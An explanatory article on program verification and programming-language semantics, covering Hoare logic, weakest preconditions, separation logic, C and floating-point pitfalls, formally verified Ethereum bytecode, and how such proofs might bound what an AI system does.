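# Program verification and programming-language semantics as a way to specify and check what machines do

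## What does it mean to verify a program?

To verify a program is to prove mathematically that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. These proofs depend on semantics, the study of programs' mathematical meaning, to define exactly what each program does. Engineers have verified processor designs, compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems, mostly where one mistake can be expensive or dangerous. Some of the current interest in program verification comes from the newer question of whether the same methods could put firm limits on what a highly capable AI system does.

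### Testing and proof

Programmers usually check a program by running it on some inputs and changing it when a result is wrong. This finds many mistakes, but there are often too many possible inputs to try them all. A function of two 64-bit numbers, each with 2^64 possible values, has 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers, each running a billion tests per second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. This is an easy case, because the function takes only two small arguments, keeps no memory of earlier calls and shares the machine with nothing else.

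The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same calculation for a real circuit, which multiplied 27-bit integers in a computer at his university. According to *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1969), one multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing all 2^54 of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra observed that the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right. Testing a device without looking inside it therefore only samples its behavior, and the sample may miss entire classes of critical cases. A sample can still support a statistical estimate if future inputs resemble past ones, but that condition fails when an attacker deliberately looks for a bad input.

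The more components a program has, the less likely it is to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. For a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

From this discussion he drew his best-known line, that testing can reveal bugs but "never" their absence. Taken literally, the line is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a programmer can show that a function with a finite set of inputs is correct by trying every one. For example, two 8-bit numbers make only 65,536 pairs, which a computer can test in a moment. If the function's result depends only on the two numbers, testing every pair successfully proves the function correct.

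For larger sets of inputs, a proof has to cover all the cases without checking each one, which it can do by reasoning from the text of the program. Suppose a function takes a 64-bit number a and returns a + a, and the claim is that the result is always even. In school arithmetic, a + a = 2a, which is even whatever a is. Many machines discard whatever does not fit into 64 bits, which amounts to subtracting 2^64 from a sum that is too large. Since 2^64 is even, the result stays even. These two steps prove the claim for all 2^64 inputs. The claim that the result is never smaller than a also holds in school arithmetic, but it fails on such a machine, because if a is 2^63, the sum is 2^64 and the machine returns 0. The text of the program is the same in both settings, so whether the claim is true depends on what "+" means.

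In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished informal proofs, which are rigorous enough to convince an intelligent and sceptical human, from formal proofs, which are so detailed that a computer can check them. Most of the modern field aims for formal proofs because proofs about programs tend to be long and dull, and human readers skip parts of them.

### The form of a verification claim

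Every verification claim has the same form:

> This program, under this semantics and these assumptions, meets this specification.

A small example from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduces most of the vocabulary. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, while q counts 0, 1, 2, 3. The loop then stops because 5 is larger than 2.

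The specification of such a program usually has two parts. A **precondition** is what must hold before the code runs. For division, x must be at least 0 and y must be greater than 0. A **postcondition** is what must hold afterwards. For division, x must equal r + y × q, and r must be smaller than y. The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition. If someone calls the division program with y = 0, the specification guarantees nothing about the result.

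The semantics defines, among other things, what happens when a number exceeds the largest one the machine can hold. Hoare listed three conventions: the program never completes the operation, the result stays at the maximum, or the count starts again from zero. He chose axioms of arithmetic that hold under all three, so his proof about division does too. Few proofs hold this generally, and the claim above about a + a and a depends on which convention applies.

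A program has **partial correctness** if its result is right whenever it ends, and **total correctness** if it also always ends. Hoare's theorem about the division program has no precondition on y (he assumed only that the numbers are not negative). If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 from r forever. The theorem is still true, because it only covers runs that end. Hoare's rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates. Infinite loops aside, he thought it probably better to prove the "conditional" property and let the machine give a warning when it had to abandon a run. With the precondition that y is greater than 0, the program is totally correct, since r decreases on every pass and cannot go below zero.

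Many programs, such as operating systems and web servers, are meant to run until someone switches them off, so there is no point at which a postcondition applies. The American computer scientist Leslie Lamport encountered this problem in programs that run several processes at once. He recalls that few such programs were expected to terminate. He generalised the two halves of total correctness into two kinds of property.

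A **safety property** requires that something bad never happens. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. He proved that the first process never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. Partial correctness is also a safety property, where the bad event is stopping with a wrong answer. A **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens, such as the program terminating or every message in the buffer reaching its reader.

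Safety and liveness properties differ in the evidence that could refute them. When a program violates a safety property, an observer can identify the step where the violation occurs after finitely many steps. No finite observation can refute a liveness property, because the required event may still happen later. Liveness is often too weak in practice, since a server that takes a century to answer still meets the requirement to answer eventually. An engineer who needs the answer within ten milliseconds should write that deadline into the specification. This makes the requirement a safety property, because a violation is observable as soon as the deadline passes.

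A verifier is **sound** if it never accepts a false claim. A tool that tests a program only on inputs from 0 to 1,000 and then reports "correct for all inputs" is unsound, since the program may fail at 1,001. A sound verifier may still reject a true claim or run out of time on it, and one that rejects every claim is sound but useless.

The **trusted base** of a proof is everything the proof assumes without proving it. For example, a proof about the text of the division program assumes that the compiler translates "subtract" into machine instructions that subtract. Hoare already named the compiler and the hardware as things his proofs depended on. He expected that people could one day prove these correct too, and that confidence in a program's results would then be limited only by the reliability of the electronics. A modern list also includes the specification, the proof checker, the software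 libraries and the mathematical model of the hardware. Verification can remove an item from the list, but it usually adds another. Someone who proves a compiler correct no longer has to trust the compiler, but does have to trust the description of the processor it produces code for.

### Whether the specification matches the intention

In the everyday sense, whether a program is "correct" depends on whether it meets its specification and whether the specification captures what the people concerned want the program to do. Proof can establish only the first, because it relates one mathematical object to another. What people want is not a mathematical object until someone writes it down, and the result is another specification, which again may or may not capture what they want.

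A program can meet its specification without doing what was intended. Hoare's postcondition for a division program requires that x = r + y × q and that r be smaller than y. A program that just sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 terminates and meets this postcondition, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 is smaller than 1, but it hasn't divided anything. A verifier that accepted it would have made no error, because the postcondition doesn't require x and y to keep their starting values. Hoare called the postcondition a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correctness.

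A proof moves trust from the program to its specification, which is most useful when the specification is much shorter than the program. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* gives a machine-readable version of a routine with two nested loops that computes the factorial of n, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Its specification takes two short lines: n is at least 0, and the result equals the factorial of n. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can judge those lines without reading the loops. A proof is much less useful when the specification is as long as the program, or when nobody can say exactly what they want the program to do.

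### Early history

The factorial routine is also where the subject began. On 24 June 1949 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, "Checking a large routine", at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces most of the text. Turing compared the task to checking a long addition. If only the final sum is written down, the checker must go through everything at one sitting because of the carries, but if the total of each column is there too, he can check the columns one by one. Turing proposed that the programmer should similarly write down assertions about the state of the machine at marked points, and that the checker should verify each step between them independently. To show that the routine ends, the programmer should name a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. Wiedijk,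 in *A large routine*, finds the main concepts of the best approach to verification known today in these three pages. They also contain an early case of a missing assumption. Turing claimed that the machine would stop with the factorial of n in its store, provided that this was below 2^40, and remarked that he had ignored the condition. The factorial of 15 already exceeds that limit. The talk remained little known, and the printed version did not help, since it contained several transcription errors according to the archive's catalogue entry, Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. A corrected text appeared only in 1984.

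Eighteen years after the talk, the American computer scientist Robert Floyd arrived at the same idea, in what Leroy calls a rediscovery. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart and proved that if the initial values satisfy one relation, the final values satisfy another. He credited the proof methods to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. He thought his proposal that such standards of proof could define the meaning of a programming language, without reference to any particular machine, was new. Two years later, Hoare extended the approach from flowcharts to program text, with a compact notation that joins precondition, program and postcondition. He argued for it largely on financial grounds. Testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, he wrote, and errors found after release could cost even more. But he did not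 expect quick success, because program proving would be hard even for very able programmers and perhaps possible only for quite simple designs.

### Where a proof about an AI system could attach

A claim about an AI system has to take the same form as any other, with a definite program, a semantics, assumptions and a specification. There are three places where such a claim could attach:

- **The network.** A neural network is a very large arithmetical function whose constants come from training, and one can try to prove things about that function. An example is the claim that no change to an image below a certain size alters the label that the network assigns to it.
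- **The software around it.** Ordinary code passes the network's outputs on to files, other programs and the internet. Here the claim might be that no output whatever, good or bad, leads to the deletion of a file outside one directory. Such a proof can treat the network as a closed box.
- **Its effects in the world.** This would be a claim that the system's actions never cause some physical or social harm. To state it at all, one needs a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts, and the accuracy of that description joins the trusted base.

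## How is a program given a mathematical meaning?

Nobody can prove anything about a program until its language has a semantics. There are three classical ways to give one, and a very small language is enough to show all of them. Its variables hold whole numbers, and it has four kinds of command:

- `v := e` computes the expression e and puts its value into the variable v.
- `A; B` runs A and then B.
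- `if b then A else B` runs A if the condition b is true, and B otherwise.
- `while b do A` runs A again and again for as long as b is true.

Hoare's division program looks like this in the small language:

`q := 0; r := x; while r ≥ y do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)`

### Operational semantics

Operational semantics defines a program's meaning by the steps that an idealised machine takes when it runs the program. At any moment, the machine has some program text left to run and a state, which is the current value of every variable. If "done" stands for a program with nothing left to run, four rules cover the whole language:

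- **Assignment.** `v := e` becomes done, and v takes the value that e had before the step.
- **Sequence.** In `A; B`, the machine takes a step of A. Once A is done, the machine drops it, which leaves B.
- **If.** `if b then A else B` becomes A if b is true in the current state, and B if it is false.
- **While.** `while b do A` becomes `if b then (A; while b do A) else done`.

The last rule puts a copy of the loop after its body, so a short program can run for any number of steps. For x = 17 and y = 5, the program reaches the answer in 24 steps. In the table, W stands for the whole loop.

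| Steps taken | Program left to run | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | W | 0 | 17 |
| 5 | if r ≥ y then (r := r − y; q := q + 1; W) else done | 0 | 17 |
| 6 | r := r − y; q := q + 1; W | 0 | 17 |
| 8 | q := q + 1; W | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | W | 1 | 12 |
| 16 | W | 2 | 7 |
| 22 | W | 3 | 2 |
| 24 | done | 3 | 2 |

If y is 0, the machine keeps returning to W with r unchanged and q one larger, so it never reaches "done". Operational semantics represents a program that runs forever as an endless sequence of steps.

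A semantics can define how much computation counts as one step in different ways. The rules above evaluate an expression such as r − y in a single step, while those in *Structured Transition Semantics* use separate steps to look up each variable and then do the subtraction. The result is the same for a program that runs alone, but it can differ when two programs share variables.

### Denotational semantics

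Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, wanted to match programs with mathematical objects independently of any machine. They began with the difference between numerals and numbers. The binary numeral 1101 is a string of symbols that denotes the number thirteen. Their definition gives a numeral's value in terms of its parts. The numeral 0 denotes zero and 1 denotes one. Appending a 0 to a numeral doubles its value, and appending a 1 doubles the value and adds one. So 1, 11, 110 and 1101 denote 1, 3, 6 and 13. The numeral 001101 also denotes 13. Without such a definition, it makes no sense to ask for a proof that adding numerals digit by digit gives the numeral for the sum.

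In the same way, a command denotes a function from states to states, and `A; B` denotes the function that applies A's function and then B's. The commands `q := 0; r := x` and `r := x; q := 0` denote the same function, so they have the same meaning, although the machine passes through different states on the way.

A loop is harder, because its meaning refers to itself. Fix y at 5, and let L be the function that takes the values of q and r before the loop to their values after it. Running the loop's test once gives an equation for L:

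- L(q, r) = L(q + 1, r − 5) if r ≥ 5
- L(q, r) = (q, r) if r < 5

The right-hand sides turn any candidate for L into another function. A solution is a candidate that comes out unchanged, which mathematicians call a fixed point. To find one, start with a function L₀ that is undefined for every input, put it into the right-hand sides to get L₁, put that in to get L₂, and so on. L₁ gives an answer only when r is below 5, L₂ when r is below 10, L₃ when r is below 15 and L₄ when r is below 20. For the example,

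L₄(0, 17) = L₃(1, 12) = L₂(2, 7) = L₁(3, 2) = (3, 2).

Each approximation keeps the earlier answers and adds new ones. Together, the approximations make up the function that divides r by 5, adds the quotient to q and leaves the remainder in r.

If y is 0, the equation becomes L(q, r) = L(q + 1, r) for every r, and all the approximations are undefined everywhere. A function that returns (42, 0) for every input also satisfies the equation, although no machine would produce that answer by running the loop. Scott and Strachey therefore allowed partial functions, which are undefined for some inputs, and took the least solution, the one whose answers every other solution shares. For y = 0, this is the function that is undefined everywhere, which matches a loop that never ends.

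They also had to show that a least solution always exists. They represented "undefined" as an extra element below all the ordinary states, and ordered functions by how much they define. An operation on functions is monotonic if a more defined input never gives a less defined output. Every monotonic operation on an ordered set of this kind has a least fixed point. The operations that arise from programs are also continuous, a stronger property that ensures the approximations L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on converge to that fixed point.

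### Axiomatic semantics

Axiomatic semantics gives rules for proving statements about programs, and defines a program's meaning as whatever can be proved about it with those rules. Hoare wrote these statements as P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, and Q ends, then R is true afterwards.

Hoare's axiom for assignment works backwards. Whatever should hold of v after `v := e` must already hold of e before it. For example, for r ≥ 0 to hold after `r := r − y`, r − y ≥ 0 must hold before it. This is the same as r ≥ y, the condition that the loop tests. Applying the axiom only requires replacing v by e in a formula, so a computer can check the step by comparing text. The next section uses this axiom, with rules for sequences and loops, to prove the division program correct. The axiom assumes that evaluating e has no side effects. Hoare noted that in a language where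 evaluating an expression can alter a variable, the programmer would first have to prove that evaluating e does not.

Axioms can also leave some behavior unspecified, as Hoare's nine axioms of arithmetic do with overflow. A programmer who relies on numbers wrapping around to zero can add an axiom for that. Hoare required such an axiom to appear among the program's preconditions, so that anyone moving the program to another machine would know what to check. If the programmer relied on wrapping without noticing, the attempt to prove the program correct from the nine axioms alone would fail and reveal this.

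### When the three agree

For this small language, the three kinds of semantics are consistent with one another. The operational and denotational versions agree if the machine reaches "done" in some final state exactly when the program's function gives that state, and runs forever exactly when the function is undefined. For the loop, the number of passes links the two, because Lₙ gives an answer exactly for states from which the loop ends after fewer than n passes. The run from 17 took three passes, so L₄ is the first approximation that gives an answer for that starting state.

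The axiomatic version agrees with the other two if its rules are sound, meaning that every statement they prove is true of every run of the machine. Ideally, every true statement would also have a proof, but this runs into limits on what anyone can prove in arithmetic, which a later section covers. In practice soundness matters most, because it lets someone reason with Hoare's short rules and rely on the result for the machine's individual steps.

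### Why real languages are harder

The C standard gives no meaning to a program that adds 1 to the largest signed integer. It calls this undefined behaviour, and a compiler may translate such a program into anything. Suppose a programmer tries to catch overflow with `if (x + 1 < x) stop();`. On a processor with 32-bit integers that wrap around, the test succeeds when x is 2,147,483,647, because the sum is −2,147,483,648. But the compiler may assume that undefined behaviour never occurs, so that x + 1 is always larger than x and the test is always false. It can then delete the test and the call to `stop`. The widely used compilers GCC and Clang both do this. The programmer's mistake was to rely on the processor's semantics instead of C's. A safe version compares x with the largest integer before adding 1.

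A C verifier therefore has to prove that a program has no undefined behaviour before it can prove anything else. With y = 0 and signed integers, q in the division program eventually passes the largest value, so in C the program has undefined behaviour instead of looping forever.

Floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values, break the laws of arithmetic in another way. The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits and rounds off the rest. If x is 2^54 (about 1.8 × 10^16) and y is 1, then r − y rounds back to 2^54. The division program then runs forever, even though y is greater than 0 and the proof that r decreases on every pass is correct for whole numbers. A compiler that rearranges a sum can also change the result, because (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0 in this format and (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1.

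When processes share variables, the result can depend on what counts as a single step. If two processes each run `q := q + 1` from q = 0, and each assignment is a single step, q ends at 2. If reading q and writing it back are separate steps, both processes can read 0 before either writes, and q ends at 1.

On modern processors, a program can produce results that no ordering of its steps would explain. Let a and b start at 0. One process sets a to 1 and then reads b, while the other sets b to 1 and then reads a. If the four steps happen one at a time, with each process's steps in order, at least one process reads a 1. On Intel and Arm processors both can read 0, because each core may hold its own write in a private buffer before the other core can see it. A memory model defines which values a read may return, and Arm's allows more results of this kind than Intel's. A proof that two processes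 never enter the same section of code at once can therefore be correct if the steps happen in some order, but fail on the actual chip.

### Machine-readable semantics

A formal proof can't refer to a standard written in English, so researchers have rewritten parts of several standards for proof assistants, which are programs for writing proofs and checking every step. For C, they have defined large subsets that leave out or restrict the language's most troublesome features. The official standard for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers run, includes formal step rules similar to those above, and researchers have translated these into proof assistants. Arm publishes machine-readable definitions of its processors' instructions, and there are versions of these for proof assistants too.

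The Ethereum virtual machine has several formal models. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers that all run the same small programs, called contracts. A contract consists of bytecode, a string of numbered instructions that nobody can patch once it is deployed. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, proved theorems about eight pieces of bytecode deployed between 2017 and 2026. AI agents wrote the proofs, which rest on a semantics called Jaune, about 45,500 lines in the proof assistant Lean. Jaune is executable, so the definitions in the proofs can also run Ethereum's official tests. It passed all 34,205 test cases for the versions of Ethereum's rules in force since May 2025.

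Baek worked from the bytes rather than the source code because a compiler bug had made a theft possible. On 30 July 2023, attackers took tens of millions of dollars from pools of money on Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. The source code specified one lock shared by all the functions that move money, so that no one could call a second function while the first was still running, but three versions of the compiler gave each function a separate lock. Someone who verified the source code and trusted the compiler would have wrongly concluded that the lock worked. Jaune reproduces the attack's mechanism on the actual bytes, using an example in which an attacker who owns all 2,000 of a pool's tokens cashes in 200, gains 106 new ones during the withdrawal, and ends up with 1,906 tokens in a pool whose records show only 1,800. Baek proved that the lock keeps the second call out in the output of a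 later compiler version.

Such proofs are much longer than the code. For WETH9, a contract that holds about 2.16 million ether (Ethereum's currency), Baek reports 15,221 lines of Lean for 3,124 bytes, or about five lines per byte. The trading contract Uniswap V2 has 95,581 lines for 11,293 bytes, about eight and a half per byte. The contract with the fewest lines of its own, a Curve token called 3Crv, has 9,745 for 2,276 bytes, a little over four per byte.

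Part of this length comes from details that a simpler semantics would leave out. Every instruction on Ethereum has a fee measured in "gas", and a transaction that runs out of gas fails, so a proof that a withdrawal will succeed must count the gas. Baek proved an exact formula for the gas that a WETH9 withdrawal uses. Baek then checked the formula against 3,748 real withdrawals from October 2026, and it gave the exact amount of gas used in each.

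The width of numbers also matters. Ethereum's designers specified the fee for one of the eight contracts in Python, where integers have no upper limit, but the bytecode computes it in 256-bit words. Baek proved that the two can differ and constructed a case in which a user pays less than the specified fee, so the deployed code does not guarantee that every user pays at least that fee. The case has no practical importance, because the user would still have to pay more than 10^47 times all the ether in existence.

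People sometimes add a false axiom to a semantics on purpose. Smart contracts find their data with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into one of 2^256 values. Some inputs must share a value because there are more inputs than values, but several verification tools assume that this never happens. DeepSEA's developers called their version of this axiom "actually false, but 'true enough'". Such an axiom may contradict the rest of mathematics, and any claim can be proved from a contradiction. Baek instead lists, in each theorem that needs the assumption, which hash values must differ.

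A proof applies to the real machine only as far as its semantics matches that machine, and no theorem can establish that match. For Jaune, the evidence comes from the official tests and the real transactions, the same kind of evidence that Dijkstra found inadequate for programs. Testing is more useful here, because many proofs share one semantics and every test of it supports all of them. A semantics can also go out of date. Ethereum's next upgrade, Amsterdam, will change the price of gas, and Baek's theorems don't apply to any history that continues past it, even though the contracts' bytes will stay the same.

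## How is a program proved correct?

To prove a program correct, one breaks a claim about the whole program into claims about its individual commands, until only ordinary mathematical statements are left. These claims are usually written as Hoare triples, introduced in the previous section. A triple is now written {P} A {Q}, where P is the precondition, A the program and Q the postcondition. Hoare originally put the braces around the program. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, explain that putting them around the conditions instead makes it possible to insert further conditions between the lines of a program.

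### Hoare's rules

Five rules cover the small language from the previous section:

- **Assignment.** {P with e in place of v} `v := e` {P} is always true.
- **Sequence.** From {P} A {M} and {M} B {Q}, conclude {P} `A; B` {Q}.
- **If.** From {P and b} A {Q} and {P and not b} B {Q}, conclude {P} `if b then A else B` {Q}.
- **While.** From {I and b} A {I}, conclude {I} `while b do A` {I and not b}.
- **Consequence.** From {P} A {Q}, conclude {P′} A {Q′}, provided that P′ implies P and Q implies Q′.

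The statement I in the while rule is a **loop invariant**, which is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. If one pass preserves I, then so does any number of passes, so a proof about a single pass is enough even for a loop that runs a million times. The loop can only stop when b is false, and I is still true at that point.

The consequence rule requires ordinary mathematics, because whoever applies it must show that one formula implies another. The other four rules only rearrange formulas.

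### A complete proof of the division program

The division program is

`q := 0; r := x; while r ≥ y do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)`

The precondition is x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y. For the invariant I, take

x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0.

When the program divides 17 by 5, q·5 + r is 17 at the start and end of every pass. The invariant can be false in the middle of a pass. After the first subtraction, r is 12 but q is still 0, so q·5 + r is 12. This is allowed because the while rule only requires I to be true again at the end of the pass.

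The proof of partial correctness has three steps, and each works backwards from what should hold at the end.

1. The first two assignments make I true. For I to hold after `r := x`, the assignment rule requires x = q·y + x and x ≥ 0 beforehand. For that to hold after `q := 0`, it requires x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0. The equation is always true, and the precondition includes x ≥ 0.
2. One pass preserves I. For I to hold after `q := q + 1`, the rule requires x = (q + 1)·y + r and r ≥ 0. For that to hold after `r := r − y`, it requires x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0. The equation multiplies out to x = q·y + r, which is part of I. The inequality is the same as r ≥ y, which the loop has just tested.
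3. The while rule now gives I and "not r ≥ y" at the end of the loop. Together they are x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which is the postcondition.

The sequence rule joins the assignments to the loop, which completes the proof.

For total correctness, the loop also has to end. Apt and Olderog give a version of the while rule with two more requirements, due to Susan Owicki and David Gries. There must be a whole-number quantity that is never negative while the invariant holds, and every pass must lower it. Here that quantity is r, which each pass replaces with r − y. This is smaller because y > 0. The proof about a single pass can use only the invariant and the loop's test, so Apt and Olderog add y > 0 to the invariant. It stays true because the program never changes y. Since r starts at x and falls by at least 1 on each pass, the loop ends after at most x passes.

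Suppose that y may be 0, so that the precondition is only x ≥ 0. The proof of partial correctness still works, because none of its three steps used y > 0. But when y = 0, the postcondition requires 0 ≤ r < 0, which no number satisfies. A triple with an impossible postcondition can only be true if the program never ends, so the proof shows that the program runs forever when it divides by zero. The termination proof fails in this case because r − 0 is not smaller than r.

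Hoare wrote his own proof of this program in twelve numbered lines and called it "excessively tedious". Ten of the lines each apply one of his rules, which takes no thought once the invariant is known. The other two are facts of arithmetic, such as x = x + y × 0. Most later work on program proofs is aimed at having a computer do steps like those ten.

### Weakest preconditions

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, turned Hoare's rules into a calculation. For a program A and a postcondition Q, he defined the weakest precondition wp(A, Q), which is true in exactly those starting states from which A is certain to end with Q true. For example, wp(`r := r − y`, r ≥ 0) is r ≥ y. The condition r ≥ y + 10 is also sufficient, but it excludes some starting states that work. Unlike Hoare's preconditions, which only had to be sufficient and allowed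 a program to run forever, weakest preconditions are also necessary and guarantee termination.

For programs without loops, anyone can calculate the weakest precondition by following the text from the end to the beginning:

- wp(`v := e`, Q) is Q with e in place of v.
- wp(`A; B`, Q) is wp(A, wp(B, Q)).
- wp(`if b then A else B`, Q) requires wp(A, Q) if b is true, and wp(B, Q) if b is false.

Dijkstra also used weakest preconditions to construct programs. Suppose a program must set m to the larger of x and y, so that m equals one of them and is at least as large as both. The weakest precondition of `m := x` for this goal simplifies to x ≥ y, so the program should test x ≥ y before making that assignment. By the same calculation, it should test y ≥ x before `m := y`. The two tests cover every case, so the program is complete, and the calculations used to construct it also prove it correct.

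A loop is more difficult because nobody knows in advance how many passes it will make. Dijkstra defined its weakest precondition as the set of states from which, for some k, the loop ends correctly after at most k passes. For the division loop, increasing k gives the same stages as the approximations L₁, L₂ and so on in its denotational semantics. The definition is exact, but it gives no simple formula to calculate with.

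Verifiers therefore ask the programmer to write an invariant at each loop, along with a decreasing quantity, and use these in place of the exact weakest precondition. Dijkstra proved a theorem that justifies the substitution. If every pass preserves the invariant and lowers a quantity that can't go below zero, then the loop ends from any state in which the invariant holds, and the invariant is still true at the end. For the division program, the calculation leaves four formulas:

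- **Start.** If x ≥ 0 and y > 0, then x = 0·y + x, x ≥ 0 and y > 0.
- **One pass.** If x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0, y > 0 and r ≥ y, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y), r − y ≥ 0 and y > 0.
- **Progress.** Under the same conditions, r − y < r.
- **End.** If x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0, y > 0 and r < y, then x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y.

These formulas, called verification conditions, contain no assignments and no loop. If they are true for all whole numbers, the program is totally correct.

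A mistake in the program makes at least one of these conditions false. Suppose the programmer writes `while r > y` instead of `while r ≥ y`. In the "End" formula, r < y then has to follow from r ≤ y, but it doesn't when r = y. The same case makes the program fail when it runs. With x = 5 and y = 5, it stops at once with quotient 0 and remainder 5. A condition can also fail because the invariant is too weak, even though the program is right, so the programmer has to find out which is at fault.

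### Two pointers to one memory cell

The assignment rule assumes that each variable has its own storage. But in many languages a variable can hold a pointer, which is the address of a memory cell, and two variables can hold the same address. In *Separation Logic*, Reynolds writes [x] for the contents of the cell at address x. Suppose the cell at y contains 3, and the program runs `[x] := 4`. The cell at y still contains 3 if x and y are different addresses, but if they are the same, it now contains 4, even though the command doesn't mention y.

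Assignment through a pointer breaks a rule that proofs about ordinary variables rely on. The rule says that if a statement is true before a command, and the command assigns to none of the statement's variables, the statement is still true afterward. The command `[x] := 4` stores 4 in the memory cell at address x but assigns to no variable, so by this rule "[y] = 3" would remain true. But if x and y are equal, "[y] = 3" becomes false, because [y] is the same cell and now contains 4.

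One could add the condition x ≠ y, but 100 pointers would require 4,950 conditions, one for each pair. Linked lists, in which each cell holds the address of the next, are even harder to handle this way. To prove that a program reverses one list and leaves another unchanged, Reynolds would have had to state that no cell except the end marker is reachable from both. He observed that this way of reasoning scales poorly even when the program's data structures share no cells.

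Researchers in artificial intelligence had met the same difficulty, which they called the frame problem, when they tried to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to solve it for programs. The logic adds a new kind of "and", written ∗. The statement P ∗ Q is true if the memory can be divided into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. For example, x ↦ 4 describes a piece of memory with just one cell, at address x, containing 4. So x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3 can be true only if x and y are different, because a single cell can't be in both parts. Joining 100 such descriptions with ∗ makes all the addresses distinct without any further conditions.

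The **frame rule** then allows a proof to ignore the rest of the memory:

> From {P} A {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} A {Q ∗ R}, provided that A assigns to no variable in R.

The command `[x] := 4` turns a cell x with any contents into x ↦ 4, so by the rule it leaves a separate cell y ↦ 3 unchanged. The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic is a stronger claim than one of Hoare's. If A uses a cell that P doesn't describe and that A hasn't created, this counts as an error and makes the triple false. So if the triple is true, A never touches the cells in R.

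The benefit is greater for whole procedures. O'Hearn's *Separation Logic* (2019) considers a procedure that deletes a binary tree, in which each cell points to a left and a right subtree. The procedure's precondition is that the memory contains exactly this tree, and its postcondition is that nothing is left. It calls itself on the left subtree, then on the right subtree, and then frees the top cell. The frame rule shows that the first call leaves the top cell and the right subtree unchanged, and that the second leaves the top cell unchanged. Hoare's rule for recursive procedures lets the proof assume that the inner calls meet the specification while proving it for the outer call. This is not circular, because an inner call always finishes before the outer one.

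Structures whose parts overlap take more work to verify. Reynolds's procedure for copying trees also works when two branches of the original share a subtree. The frame rule can't separate branches that have cells in common, so for this case he needed a stronger specification, under which everything true of the old memory stays true while the procedure runs.

Programs that run at the same time cause a similar problem even without pointers. If x starts at 0, `x := x + 1; x := x + 1` and `x := 2` each leave it at 2 when run alone. When they run together, x can end up as 2, 3 or 4, depending on when the second program makes its assignment. In the 1970s, Owicki and Gries solved this by writing a separate proof for each process, with a condition before every command, and then checking that no assignment in one process can make a condition in the other's proof false. They called such proofs interference-free.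 Two processes with 100 assignments each can require 20,000 checks. Concurrent separation logic avoids most of these checks by giving each process its own part of the memory. A process can also hand over a cell, after which its proof no longer permits it to use that cell.

### Who does what in a mechanical proof

Four kinds of tool carry out such proofs or replace them with another kind of check. They differ mainly in how much a person has to supply.

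| Method | What a person supplies | What is automatic | What a user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-based verifier | Specification, loop invariants, occasional hints | Deriving the verification conditions and proving them | The program that derives the conditions, and the SMT solver |
| Proof assistant | Definitions, theorem, main steps of the proof | Small steps, and the checking of every step | The kernel, the definitions and any added axioms |
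| Model checker | A model with finitely many states, and a property | Visiting every reachable state, finding a counterexample | The checker, and the match between model and program |
| Abstract interpretation | The range of possible inputs, and a review of the alarms | Finding invariants and listing possible errors | The analyser and its rules for approximation |

The rest of the trusted base, such as the specification, the semantics and the compiler, is the same in all four cases.

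### SMT-based verifiers

Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in. In Dafny, the division program looks like this:

```
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires x >= 0 && y > 0
  ensures  x == q * y + r && 0 <= r < y
{
  q := 0;
  r := x;
  while r >= y
    invariant x == q * y + r && r >= 0
    decreases r
  {
    r := r - y;
    q := q + 1;
  }
}
```

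The programmer writes the four lines that begin with `requires`, `ensures`, `invariant` and `decreases`, and Dafny does the rest of the proof. Dafny doesn't let a method change its own inputs, so this one can't meet its postcondition by setting x to 0 and y to 1.

Dafny derives verification conditions much like the four above and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. To prove a formula, the solver searches for values that make it false. If there are none, the formula is true. For the "One pass" condition, the solver searches in part for numbers with x = q·y + r but x ≠ (q + 1)·y + (r − y). It can multiply out the right-hand side and treat the product q·y as a single unknown p. Then x = p + r and x ≠ p + y + r − y would both have to hold, which is impossible because the y terms cancel.

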